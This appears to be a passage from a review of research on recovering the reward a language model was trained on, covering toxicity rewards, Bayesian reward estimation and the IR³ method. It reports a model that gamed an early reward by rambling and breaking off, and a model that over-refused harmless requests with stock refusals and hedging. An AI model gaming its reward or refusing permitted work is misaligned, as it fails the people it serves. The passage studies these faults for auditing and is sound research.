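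A reward's high accuracy at classifying toxicity is weak evidence that it is the right reward, because many different rewards can classify toxicity well. Joselowitz and colleagues obtained eight rewards with similarly high accuracy that gave quite different scores to the same kinds of text.

A later paper by several of the same researchers, *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025), addresses this ambiguity by concentrating on the pairs of responses that the current reward ranks wrongly or almost equally. A model trained on the resulting reward gave toxic responses about 6% of the time, compared with 9% for standard inverse reinforcement learning and 4% for the true reward. However, the paper's table shows that the versions that classified toxicity best had rewards further from the true one than the standard methods did, which contradicts its text.

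In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) keep a probability distribution over the reward weights and narrow it as they add data in five rounds. A model trained on the average reward after one round avoided toxic words by rambling, repeating itself and breaking off. Training with the rewards from later rounds went much as it did with the true reward.

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares a model before and after training. If the training maximised a reward with a penalty for moving away from the original model, a response that became much more likely must have a high reward. A network learns to pick out one response by the trained model from a set that also contains four by the original. For five known reward models, the network's scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with the true rewards. Models trained on the recovered rewards won 46–49% of comparisons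 with the models they were meant to reproduce, where 50% would mean no difference.

Beigi and colleagues look for a reward that explains the change in the model's behaviour, rather than the exact reward used in training. They express it as a weighted sum of features that an algorithm finds in the network's activations. In a model that had learned to be overcautious, 19 features stood out, which represented stock refusals, hedging and safety phrases. Penalising these features reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2% and slightly increased refusals of harmful ones. The method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of a fault to find such features, so someone must already know what fault to look for.
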